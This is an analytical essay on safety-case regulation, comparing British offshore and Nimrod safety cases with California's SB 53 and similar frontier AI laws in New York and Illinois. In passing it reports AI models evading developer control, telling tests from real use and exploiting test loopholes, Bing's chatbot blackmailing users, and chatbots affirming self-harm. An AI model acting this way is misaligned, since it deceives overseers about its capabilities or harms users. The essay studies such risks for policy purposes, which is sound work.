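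One common way to search for hazards is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. A team of engineers and operating staff goes through the plant drawings one section of pipe at a time and considers a fixed set of deviations for each, such as no flow, too much flow, reverse flow or too much pressure. For the pump on Piper Alpha, the team would ask how fuel could flow when the pump was supposed to be out of service. Someone would probably suggest that a worker might restart the pump without knowing about the maintenance. The team would then ask what prevents that, and find that the only safeguard was a paper permit.

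Next, the operator estimates the risk. Suppose engineers expect a large leak at that pump once in 20 years, one in 50 of those leaks to ignite, and the shelter where the crew gathers to fail in one in ten of those fires. Multiplying these figures gives one fire that reaches the crew every 10,000 years. The result is only as accurate as the three estimates. It also assumes that the shelter's chance of failing does not depend on what caused the leak, which would be wrong if the same neglected maintenance had weakened the pump and the shelter.

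The operator then has to argue that it has made the risk as low as reasonably practicable under the test from *Edwards*. It must show why it chose these precautions and rejected others, and that its management system will keep them working. For the crew's shelter, for instance, it has to say how long the walls and air supply would last in a fire and how people would get off before then.

The operator submits the whole safety case to HSE and, unlike an American meat plant with its hazard plan, may not run the installation until HSE accepts it. Under its guidance, HSE may reject a safety case or ask for a different design, and it judges designs using its own knowledge of good practice and of the alternatives. The operator remains legally responsible even after HSE accepts the case, and can't defend itself after an accident by saying that HSE read it.

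An operator has to keep its safety case current. The 1992 regulations required it to resubmit the case every three years. In 2005 the government replaced that requirement with a thorough review at least every five years, partly because resubmission had produced a lot of paperwork. Before making a material change, such as connecting a new gas field, the operator must revise the case and have the Health and Safety Executive accept the revision. It must also follow the procedures described in the case. Regulations from 2015, which now govern most British offshore installations, keep this basic structure and extend it to environmental harm.

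### Have these regimes reduced harm?

The longest data series comes from ordinary British workplaces. Spence (2022), in *What difference did Robens make?*, calculates that the rate of fatal injuries at work fell by 88 percent between 1974 and 2019/20. Spence had been HSE's chief statistician, so he knew the data well but was not an impartial judge of the regime.

The rate was already falling by about 3.5 percent a year in the 1960s, before the 1974 act, and fell by an average of 4.8 percent a year afterwards. Nobody knows whether the earlier trend would have continued, but if it had, the rate would have fallen by about 80 percent over 45 years. The actual rate in 2019/20 was roughly 40 percent below what that trend would have produced, a worthwhile difference but much smaller than the headline figure.

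Other countries also improved, as Spence's figures show:

| Country | Period | Average annual fall in fatal injury rate |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | 1974–2019/20 | 4.8% |
| Poland | 1975–2015 | 4.7% |
| Canada | 1985–2018 | 4.6% |
| Spain | 1980–2019 | 4.5% |
| France | 1974–2015 | 4.4% |
| Japan | 1979–2020 | 4.2% |
| Germany | 1990–2015 | 7.2% |
| United States | 1992–2018 | 1.1% |

Spence assumes that none of these countries had a regime like Britain's, but he did not examine their laws. The periods also differ. The table gives little reason to think that Britain's approach to regulation made fatal injuries fall unusually fast. Britain's rate was low by 2018, though, at about half the European Union average after adjustment for the mix of industries.

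The results for non-fatal injuries look better for the regime. Their rate rose by 1.2 percent a year in the 1960s and fell by 4 percent a year between 1986/87 and 2019/20. But over those decades many people moved from factories into offices. Research commissioned by HSE found that the change in occupations explained about 60 percent of the fall in reported injury rates between 1986 and 2003. The remaining 40 percent includes the effects of better safety standards and everything else that changed. Spence concludes that the regime contributed to the improvement in safety but declines to reach a verdict on work-related illness.

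More recent figures do not change this picture much. HSE's *Work-related fatal injuries in Great Britain, 2026* (2026) gives a provisional total of 126 workers killed in 2025/26, compared with 495 in 1981, and reports that the decline has slowed. The count excludes deaths from disease. HSE estimates that past exposure to chemicals and dust at work causes about 13,000 deaths a year from lung disease and cancer, roughly a hundred times the number killed in accidents. Much of that exposure occurred decades ago, so the current regime can't fairly be blamed for all of these deaths. Still, a country can have an excellent accident record while missing its largest hazard.

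None of this evidence tests the safety case. Spence leaves major hazards for later work, and most of the deaths in the national figures come from causes such as falls and moving vehicles. The offshore record is more relevant but harder to interpret. HSE began collecting systematic reports of oil and gas leaks in late 1992, on Cullen's recommendation. Serious leaks became less frequent over the following two decades, but the number sometimes rose, as it did from 61 in 2008/09 to 85 the year after.

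There are no comparable leak figures from before Piper Alpha, so nobody can compare leaks under the old and new rules. Production also declined after 1999, operators reported their own leaks, and the industry ran campaigns to reduce leaks. It is encouraging that British waters have not had another disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha, but such disasters were rare under the old rules too.

The best statistical test of management-based regulation comes from American pollution law. Fourteen states had adopted planning laws like the Massachusetts one on toxic chemicals, at different times. Bennear (2007) used data on about 31,000 plants to compare how their reported toxic releases changed in states with and without such a law. Bennear compared changes rather than levels because the states that passed these laws might have had cleaner or dirtier industry to begin with.

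Releases fell by about 30 percent more at plants subject to the planning laws, and those plants were also more likely to report steps to reduce pollution at its source. Many of the laws did not require a firm to carry out its plan, so having to look for savings apparently led some firms to find ones worth making.

However, Bennear could detect the effect for only about six years after a state adopted its law. Plants may have found the cheap improvements in the first rounds of planning and had little reason to pay for expensive ones. Planning may also have become a routine that staff completed without much thought. If the cheap improvements had run out, the law had achieved what it could, but if planning had become a formality, firms might have been missing new hazards while still filing good paperwork.

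The study has limits as evidence for safety law. Plants reported their own releases, and a plant that fell below the reporting threshold could stop reporting. More importantly, a plant saves money by wasting less solvent, so its interests partly coincide with the public's, whereas finding a rare and catastrophic hazard usually only costs a company money.

### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a large surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It broke up, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister who reviewed the loss for the government, concluded in October 2009 that escaped fuel had most probably reached a very hot air duct in a compartment on the aircraft's right side. The crew could not reach the fire there or put it out.

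The danger built up through modifications over many years. The original design put hot ducts near fuel pipes, a later cooling system added more hot ducting, and in-flight refuelling gave fuel another way to escape. Each change had a purpose, and the aircraft had flown for more than 30 years without a fire of this kind. A fresh review of the whole aircraft should have found that these features were dangerous together.

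The Ministry of Defence had paid for a safety case for the Nimrod, which the manufacturer, BAE Systems, prepared with the ministry's project team between 2001 and 2005. The defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that the case was full of errors and that a competent one would have prevented the loss. When BAE Systems handed over its work, it had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and 30 percent unclassified, but it had given the ministry the impression that the task was complete. The project team accepted the work, and QinetiQ approved it without proper scrutiny.

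The safety case's hazard log included the compartment with the hot duct, where the fatal hazard lay, as number 73. The project team later classified the fire risk there as tolerable, which Haddon-Cave found it plainly was not. A regulator who checked only whether the log had an entry for that compartment would have been satisfied. The failure was in estimating how likely the hazard was and how much it mattered, rather than in identifying it in the narrow sense.

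Haddon-Cave blamed particular people and organizations, but he also blamed their shared assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long. Because of this assumption, they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. He also criticized the ministry for years of reorganization and cost-cutting, which had distracted its managers from airworthiness.

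He wanted a more independent authority for the airworthiness of military aircraft, and the ministry set one up in 2010. He also wanted to keep safety cases but rename them "risk cases," so that the writers would look for dangers instead of trying to prove that the aircraft was safe. He wanted them to be short, proportionate and easy to understand, and he wanted the people who operated the equipment to write them, not consultants. A pilot or mechanic who read one might notice that a risk rating did not match what happened on the aircraft.

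These remedies are sensible, but they depend on the people involved wanting to find problems. The Nimrod case is also a poor test of the offshore system, because the ministry was the operator's employer and in effect its own regulator, while HSE has no stake in an oil company's production. But an independent regulator could also have missed the error if it had lacked the time or knowledge to question the rating for hazard 73.

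### What these regimes had that frontier AI may lack

The regimes that worked reasonably well could draw on records of past failures. HSE knows that falls from a height kill more British workers than any other kind of accident. Offshore disasters are too rare to count in this way, but leaks, failed valves and small fires are common enough for engineers to estimate how often each step towards a disaster occurs. AI developers have plenty of test results and a growing number of incidents, but they have no equivalent of the offshore leak data, which has been reported in a common format for many years. SB 53 requires frontier developers to report certain serious incidents to the state, and these reports might eventually fill some of the gap. For now, a developer who claims that a catastrophe will happen once in 10,000 years has much less evidence for that figure than an oil company would.

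The regimes also relied on mature engineering, a condition that frontier AI meets only in part. An engineer can calculate how long a steel wall will withstand a fire of a given temperature and then test the wall. The HAZOP team on a platform has a drawing that shows where every pipe goes. Developers train an AI model instead of designing each part, and they can't yet calculate from the parts how it will behave in an untested situation. A team reviewing a frontier model can examine the software and safeguards around it as a HAZOP team would, but it has to rely mainly on experiments for the model itself.

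The regime also depended on HSE's own expertise. An inspector who knows how other platforms solve a problem can ask an operator why it chose a worse solution. SB 53 does not create a body of engineers to approve a developer's analysis before release. Governments could hire such people, and Cullen's reforms show that a state can transfer responsibility from a weak inspectorate to a stronger one within a few years. Governments would find it harder to acquire the decades of experience with similar installations that make an inspector's questions useful.

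Finally, workers took part in finding hazards. British unions gained the right to appoint workplace safety representatives in 1977, and offshore crews have elected theirs since 1989. Operators must consult these representatives when preparing or reviewing a safety case. The Robens committee assumed that workers and managers naturally shared an interest in safety. The University of Portsmouth's *The UK's Health and Safety at Work Act is 50* observes that this assumption has sometimes been problematic, and that union membership declined after 1979.

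AI companies employ many people who could spot a hazard, and SB 53 protects some of them if they report a catastrophic risk. Frontier AI therefore has part of what helped British workplaces find hazards. But a worker who lives on an oil platform could be killed by a gas leak, and so has a strong personal reason to ask about a missing valve. Most of the people a dangerous model could hurt don't work for its developer, and the employees who know the model may own shares that lose value if its release is delayed.

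## What SB 53 fixes and what it leaves to the developer

The main safety duties in SB 53 depend on the law's definition of "catastrophic risk." Developers need not mention a danger in their frameworks if it falls outside that definition. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the text the governor signed.

### What counts as a catastrophic risk

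The definition covers a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The harm must also involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model must "materially contribute" to that harm, and the risk must be "foreseeable and material." The act's list has no catch-all category for other catastrophes of similar size.

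The hypothetical chatbot that helps patients stop taking their psychiatric medication would fall outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk even if thousands of patients came to harm. Each patient's case would probably be a separate incident, and bad medical advice is not on the definition's list.

The weapons item covers help that a model gives to people, but the cyberattack item covers only attacks that the model conducts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang uses a model to write malicious code, but picks the hospitals to attack and directs every stage itself, that risk is outside the definition on a plain reading, however many patients die, unless the model has also evaded someone's control. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the bill passed, justified the list partly on the grounds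 that a frontier model can write the code for a virus, but the act covers that ability only if the model then runs the attack largely by itself.

Accidents are also hard to fit into SB 53's categories. If a model that controls a waterworks miscalculates a chemical dose and poisons a town, it has not evaded anyone's control, and a human who made the same honest mistake would not have committed murder or assault.

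The act does not define "foreseeable" or "material." A court would probably ask what a reasonable developer should have foreseen, since otherwise a company could reduce its duties by choosing not to look for risks. "Material" is harder to interpret. If a developer puts the chance of a million deaths at one in 10,000, the expected toll is 100 deaths, but the act does not specify whether so small a chance is material. The developer makes that judgement first, when it decides what its framework will cover.

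Three exclusions narrow the definition further. One removes information that people can already get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model. If a textbook prints the recipe for a nerve agent, a model that repeats the recipe does not create a catastrophic risk. The same answer from a rival's chatbot doesn't count, because that chatbot also runs on a foundation model. The exclusion is harder to apply to a model that collects steps scattered across forty scientific papers and puts them in order. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection treats such synthesis as what distinguishes a frontier model from a search engine, which suggests that the exclusion should not apply, but a developer could argue otherwise.

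Another exclusion covers lawful activity of the federal government. The last covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. This adds little, because the main definition already requires a material contribution. Under a separate section, a fall in share value does not count as property damage. A cyberattack that did $300 million of damage to a company's systems and reduced its stock market value by $5 billion would therefore not meet the financial threshold.

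### The ten matters in a framework

Within these limits, the act lists ten matters that a large developer's framework must address. Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* gives them as they now stand in the California code. The act leaves the substance of each to the developer:

| Matter | What the developer decides |
|---|---|
| 1. Incorporating standards and industry best practices | Which ones to use, and how closely to follow them |
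| 2. Defining and assessing thresholds for dangerous capabilities | What to test, how to test it, and which result counts as dangerous |
| 3. Applying mitigations based on the assessments | Which safeguards follow from which result |
| 4. Reviewing assessments and mitigations before release or extensive internal use | Who reviews them, and what would stop a release |
| 5. Using third parties to assess risks and mitigations | What role outsiders have, and how much they see |
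| 6. Updating the framework | What triggers an update, and when a modified model needs a new report |
| 7. Securing the weights of unreleased models | How much protection is enough |
| 8. Identifying and responding to critical safety incidents | How to watch for incidents and what to do about them |
| 9. Internal governance | Who in the company makes sure all this happens |
| 10. Catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models | How to assess and manage it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight |

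The weights in the seventh matter are the numbers, set during training, that determine a model's answers. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The framework must be a document that "describes how the large frontier developer approaches" the ten listed matters. The legislature did not require developers to set thresholds at a certain level or to hire outside assessors. The Assembly committee understood the duty in the same way, explaining that the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain "whether and how" they assess, mitigate and manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer that wrote "we consider outside testing case by case" would have dealt with the fifth matter.

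A developer's framework under SB 53 must contain actual protocols, so statements of intent alone would not qualify. By the time it releases a new model, the developer must also publish a transparency report summarizing the risk assessments carried out under the framework and their results. This requirement would make little sense if a developer could choose to assess nothing. Courts must also construe the act liberally in favour of its purposes. The Attorney General would therefore have a good case against an empty framework, but would find a minimal one much harder to challenge.

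Suppose two companies measure how much their models improve a novice's success rate at a laboratory task involved in making a pathogen. One company's framework sets the threshold for danger at a doubling, and the other's sets it at a tenfold improvement. Both models produce a fourfold improvement. The first company must apply the safeguards its framework prescribes for that result, while the second can release its model without them. Both would then comply with the act. If the first company skipped a safeguard, the Attorney General could sue it, even though it had set the stricter threshold.

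Some of the ten matters require a developer to look for risks. The second is the most important, because the developer must use its thresholds to identify whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. The tenth requires the developer to explain how it assesses the dangers of using a model internally before customers have it. The fifth covers outsiders' assessments of the same risks. The eighth also involves identifying something, but only incidents that have already happened.

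The legislature named biological weapons, but it did not specify whether the danger lies in a model's knowledge of virology, its ability to explain why an experiment failed, or its skill at ordering DNA without attracting attention. The developer has to work that out for each model, and doing so is real hazard identification, much like a chemical company working out how a listed substance could escape from its plant.

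None of the ten matters expressly requires the developer to search for kinds of catastrophe outside the definition. Suppose a developer's staff notice that thousands of banks are using its model to manage their cash, and that every copy reacts to a rumour by withdrawing money from the same places. This could cause a financial panic, but the model would be following its users' instructions and its actions would not be crimes, so the developer would not have to mention the risk in its framework.

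The first matter offers one indirect way around this limit. A developer that writes into its framework a standard requiring an open-ended search for risks must follow that standard. But the developer can instead choose a narrower standard, or adopt none and explain why.

### Holding developers to their own frameworks

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own framework, whereas a Massachusetts firm doesn't have to carry out its plan for toxic chemicals. If a large developer promises to test whether each new model can help someone make nerve agents, then skips the test to meet a release date, it has broken California law.

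However, the developer can change the framework it has promised to follow. It must review the framework at least once a year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The act does not require anyone to approve the change or find the justification persuasive. A company could discover on March 1 that a new model exceeds one of its thresholds, raise the threshold on March 2, release the model on March 3 and publish its reasons on April 1. The transparency report due at release might alert careful readers sooner. The rule makes weakening a framework embarrassing, which can deter companies that depend on public trust, but they can still choose to do it.

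The act also bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks either. The ban does not apply to statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If a company sincerely announced that its model could not help anyone build a weapon, but had not tested it, the statement would be in good faith but might well be unreasonable. The ban therefore gives developers some reason to investigate before they make reassuring claims. It gives them less reason to investigate risks they can avoid talking about, and it does not cover claims about harms outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk.

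Under section 22757.15, a large developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity, if it makes a banned statement or fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. For a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold, the maximum for one violation is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, so the total for a failure that lasted months could be much larger.

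Failing to notice a risk is not on this list of violations. The Attorney General would have to argue that the omission made a document non-compliant or misleading, or that it broke a promise in the framework. The penalty section also mentions only large developers. A frontier developer with less revenue must publish a basic transparency report, report serious incidents and obey the ban on false statements about catastrophic risk, but the section sets no penalty for failing to do so.

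### From SB 1047 to "trust but verify"

California's legislature had earlier passed SB 1047, a much tougher bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm and banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would also have required a safety protocol before training began, a way to shut the model down completely, and third-party audits. A new state board would have issued guidance and updated the range of models covered. If a model caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, a first penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or $10 million if that computing cost $100 million.

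Like the British duty, SB 1047's duties to take reasonable measures and avoid unreasonable risk would have let an official or a court decide that a developer's care was not good enough. SB 53 contains no such standard. According to its opening findings, collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care," but the act does not make due care a duty.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone was using a model in a high-risk setting. He also wanted a law based on evidence about where the technology was heading, and he asked three academic and policy leaders to prepare a report.

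In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took "trust but verify" as their motto and declined to support or oppose any particular bill. They argue that governments may impose useless rules if they act on weak evidence, but may act too late if they wait for strong evidence. They therefore favour laws that produce evidence by requiring companies to publish what they know, protecting whistleblowers, and collecting reports of harm.

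The "trust" in the motto is based on industry's expertise, and the "verify" on past cases in which companies knew about a danger and the public did not. Tobacco companies suppressed independent research, and energy companies documented the risks of climate change internally. Bommasani and colleagues do not claim that AI companies have the same motives, but they conclude that independent outsiders should check companies' safety claims.

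The report also divides AI risks by the strength of the evidence. It found clear harm already done by scams, biased results, privacy violations and sexual images made without consent, and growing but disputed evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. SB 53's list comes almost entirely from the disputed group. This fits the report's advice that policymakers concentrate on marginal risk, meaning danger beyond what people already face from older technology such as search engines. The Assembly committee argued that each kind of incident on the list would once have required an expert. Many of the better-documented harms also affect many people in small amounts, so a threshold of 50 casualties in one incident does not capture them.

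The list is also close to what companies were already testing for. The California Report cites OpenAI's February 2025 disclosure of medium risk levels for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and model autonomy. Anthropic supported SB 53 and told the committee that the bill would formalize practices it and many other developers already followed. Making those practices compulsory helps keep companies under competitive pressure from quietly dropping them. But a list that matches what companies already test for will not push them to look for a catastrophe that none of them has considered.

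The legislature then narrowed SB 53 in the last weeks before passing it. The amendments raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exception and the exclusions for public information and federal activity. They also removed the planned audits, which the committee had described as consistent with the California Report's emphasis on independent evaluation. The enacted law follows the report's advice on disclosure more closely than its advice on verification.

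*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up. That speed is a good reason to leave tests and safeguards to developers, but also a reason to worry about a closed list of catastrophes, which is itself a prescriptive rule and can become outdated.

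### Who can change the list

Section 22757.14 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend to the Legislature, by January 1, 2027, and every year thereafter, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model," "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer." It does not require the department to review the definition of "catastrophic risk." The department must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training a model that the act will apply, and whether outsiders can check this.

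The review thus covers which companies have duties but not which catastrophes those duties concern. Bommasani and colleagues had advised that lawmakers should be able to replace outdated thresholds, and the review applies that advice to computing power and revenue. The department could presumably mention a missing kind of catastrophe, but nobody has to look for one, and only the Legislature can add it. Giving an agency that power would not guarantee its use, since EPA has been able to list ammonium nitrate for decades and has not done so.

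New York and Illinois have since copied California's list. New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025, but amendments the next year replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Its framework duty begins in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template.

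The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that amended RAISE, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage, differ from SB 53 mainly in what they allow officials to do:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophes covered | Three kinds of incident, closed list | Same list | Same list |
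| Framework duty | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten matters | Describe "in detail" how it "handles" the same ten | Same wording as California |
| Official recommendations | Three definitions of models and developers | Any part of the law | Any part of the law |
| Power to make rules | Only to recognize equivalent federal rules on incident reporting | General power to implement the law | No general power in the sections on developers |

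New York's wording requires a little more of developers. A company would have to describe in detail how it handles outside testing, so it would need to set out an actual practice, and "case by case" would probably not be enough. Illinois keeps California's looser verb but adds yearly independent audits of developers' compliance.

Officials in New York and Illinois may use their annual reports to recommend changes to any part of their state's law, including adding a new kind of catastrophe. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later. The legislature would still have to act on the recommendation.

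New York's rulemaking power, held by a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, could matter sooner. The office could use it to specify how much detail a framework needs. It almost certainly could not add a fourth kind of catastrophe by rule, because the statute defines the term. But it may also consider requiring developers to report or publish further information that would "facilitate safety and transparency," and the law does not expressly limit that information to catastrophic risks. The office might therefore ask developers which other severe hazards they have looked for and what they found. A developer could challenge such a rule in court as going beyond the law's purpose. Neither California's act nor the Illinois bill gives an agency a comparable power to request this information.

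## Whether developers are best placed to find the hazards

The main argument for making developers identify the hazards of their own models is that they know the most about them. They see a new model before anyone else and hold its test results. The hazards of AI are also too varied for a regulator to cover with one rule. If all this is true, a legislature that writes its own list is replacing the judgement of people who understand the system with its own.

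In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum extend Coglianese and Lazer's case for management-based regulation to AI. They think regulators know too little about AI to predict where it will go, and a guardrail protects drivers only if its builders know where the road goes. They would instead make each company keep its systems on a "leash," their name for management-based regulation. They cite a fall in foodborne illness after the government required HACCP plans, but add that management-based regulation never guarantees good results.

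In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025), Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that frontier AI law should apply to companies, not to particular models or uses. For example, a law might cover any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The paper takes no position on what covered companies should have to do, so it supports putting a duty on the company as a whole, but not any specific duty.

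### What developers see before anyone else

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an unreleased model. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, after several days of internal tests. A regulator without access to the model could not have discovered the danger.

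Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that the public's reliance on developers for such knowledge may be disturbing, but they expect it to last for the foreseeable future, even if governments regulate strictly and independent testing grows. Some dangerous properties may emerge during training, when only the developer can examine the model.

Other hazards involve more than a single model. Suppose a company has a highly capable autonomous agent that lacks dangerous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass its own tests, but the agent could consult the weaker model. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this case to show why regulators should not examine models one at a time. They also mention a spy who steals a training method and an employee who sabotages the company's safety systems. The expertise argument is strongest for these hazards, because only people who know what else is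 going on inside the company would think to look for them.

But developers can be the first to examine a model and still miss its hazards. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release.

A developer's head start also ends when it releases the model, because users soon try things its testers did not. Coglianese and Crum give the example of the chat feature Microsoft added to its Bing search engine. Users could easily steer it off track after 15 or more questions, and it produced sexist and racist language and even blackmailed users. A developer that keeps records of conversations can still see more than anyone else. But the records show only the conversation, so a developer that reads a bad answer about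 medication doesn't learn whether the patient followed it.

### Who holds the test results

Developers know which tests they ran, which ones they abandoned, and how the model behaved before they added safeguards, while outsiders usually know only what developers publish.

This advantage comes mostly from access, which a legislature can give to others. Coglianese and Crum themselves suggest that a law could let regulators inspect a company's risk documentation and the relevant data and training information. If developers know more only because they keep the results to themselves, that supports making them share the results as much as it supports letting them decide which hazards count.

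Sharing test results would not give a regulator everything the developer knows. The engineers who ran a test may remember that the model behaved strangely in three runs they discarded as faulty. A regulator with a copy of the results would need experienced staff to notice that three runs were missing and ask about them.

### Hazards too varied for one rule

Coglianese and Crum point out that AI systems differ in design, training data and above all use, and that all of these keep changing. They give the example of a ban on using race as an input to a model. The model could still discriminate by relying on postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the ban might stop developers from checking for the problem. They also mention a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) database that lists more than 1,000 AI risks.

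Legislators have already misjudged the technology's direction. SB 1047 would have covered models according to the computing power used to train them. Around the time of the veto, OpenAI released o1, which performed better partly because it used more computing power on each answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that its smaller version, o1-mini, was almost certainly below the bill's threshold but could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. The flaw was in the threshold, and the bill's list of critical harms remained no less relevant after o1.

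The variety of hazards is a good reason not to rely on one fixed rule, but it does not mean that developers can find the hazards legislators miss. Much of the variety comes from what people do with a model after release. If legislators can't foresee how a hospital, a bank and a school will use the same model, its developer will struggle too. Researchers compiled the MIT database, not developers examining their own products.

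Some fixed rules are still possible despite this variety. Coglianese and Crum accept that a law might require a chatbot to give crisis line details when a user asks how to self-harm. They would add such rules to a general duty to search for hazards, because some hazards are clear enough for anyone to name.

### Knowing the model and knowing the world

Unlike a meat plant, which controls its process from the delivery of the carcass to the sealed package, an AI developer seldom controls the places where people use its model. Finding the hazards there requires knowing how a hospital ward hands over patients at the end of a shift, or which substations on a power grid share the same outdated software. A person whose former partner is stalking her may see at once that an assistant that summarizes a shared calendar will reveal where she is, a danger the engineers may overlook because they see the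 assistant as a convenient feature.

In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a street at night. According to Coglianese and Crum, the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the collision but could not determine whether she was a pedestrian, a cyclist or something else. The human supervisor was allegedly watching television on her phone. The company knew its software better than anyone, but the hazard also depended on the dark road and the distracted supervisor. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

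The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the safety practices of nine AI companies, reports a growing number of wrongful-death lawsuits against companies including OpenAI and Google. The plaintiffs claim that chatbots encouraged or affirmed self-harm by users who then died by suicide. Even if the courts reject some of these claims, a crisis counsellor could recognize the hazard from a single conversation without knowing how the model works.

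Developers already consult outside experts on the hazards they take most seriously. The Future of Life Institute notes that xAI worked with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, on its test of biological and chemical knowledge, and that Meta's framework calls for more collaboration with outside researchers in the same field. Developers could also consult nurses, grid operators and victims' groups.

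The argument from developers' expertise is therefore sound for hazards inside the model or the company, but much weaker for hazards that depend on the setting in which the model is used. A law that relies on this argument should also specify whom the developer must consult, as British law does when it requires offshore operators to consult the crew's safety representatives.

### How teams search for hazards

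Threat modelling starts with a bad outcome and works backwards through the steps that could cause it. One outcome in Meta's 2025 framework was the automated takeover of a well-defended corporate network. Meta described the steps an attacker might take, which were breaking in, finding sensitive data and moving from machine to machine. It then named a capability that would make the attack possible, such as solving hacking challenges as reliably as a professional. A developer can test for that capability long before anyone attacks a real company.

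Hazard analysis that starts from a named outcome works well with a statute that lists catastrophes. But however carefully a team reasons from "biological attack", it will not identify the hazard of a chatbot that helps patients stop their medication.

Red teaming means having people try to make a model do something harmful. Many red teams have an assigned target, such as obtaining instructions for a nerve agent. In open-ended red teaming, the testers choose their own targets and report anything that worries them, so they can find harms that nobody has listed. The results depend heavily on who the testers are. A psychiatric nurse might find the medication problem in an afternoon, but a team of programmers could miss it because they might never have that kind of conversation with the model.

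System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the whole system in which a model operates. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it because accidents can happen even when every component works as its designers intended. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent and draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. They then ask whether each control action could be unsafe if it were omitted, taken in the wrong circumstances, taken too early or too late, stopped too soon or continued too long. Finally, they look for the causes of each problem they find.

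Suppose a hospital uses a model to draft medication orders, and a nurse approves each order before a pump delivers the drug. One unsafe action is approving a dose that is too high. The analysts ask why a competent nurse would do that. They learn that the model has been right several hundred times in a row, that the screen displays the dose but not the patient's weight, and that 20 other orders are waiting. Training the model better would make wrong doses rarer, but it would also make the nurse trust the model more.

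Unlike a HAZOP, STPA does not need a drawing of every part, because it treats the model as a single box in a larger diagram. A developer can also use it on its own operations. If a model writes the company's code and an engineer reviews alerts about suspicious behaviour, the analysts would ask what happens when alerts arrive faster than the engineer can read them. To analyse the hospital, though, the analysts need someone who has worked on the ward, and the developer may never have seen the screen used there.

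### Estimating what a search has missed

Even in an industry as old as construction, written hazard assessments leave out many hazards. In *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, Carter and Smith (2006) examined method statements, in which British builders describe how they will do a job safely. They compared the hazards listed with those the builders should have identified from existing knowledge. The builders identified at most 90 percent on a nuclear project, 73 percent on a railway project, and 67 percent on a project that combined railway and general construction work.

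Three projects are a small sample, and construction is not much like AI. But AI developers would probably miss a larger share of hazards than the builders did. The builders were looking for familiar dangers such as falls and collapsing trenches, and they still missed between a tenth and a third of them. The study also could not count hazards that nobody in the industry knew about. For a new AI model, there is no complete list to compare a developer's findings with.

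It is still possible to estimate what is missing by having two teams search separately. Suppose one team finds 12 hazards in a model and another finds 10, and 6 of them are on both lists. Together the teams have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different hazards. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, or half. If it was equally likely to find any hazard, then its 10 findings are also about half of all the hazards there are:

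estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

About 4 hazards therefore remain unseen. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

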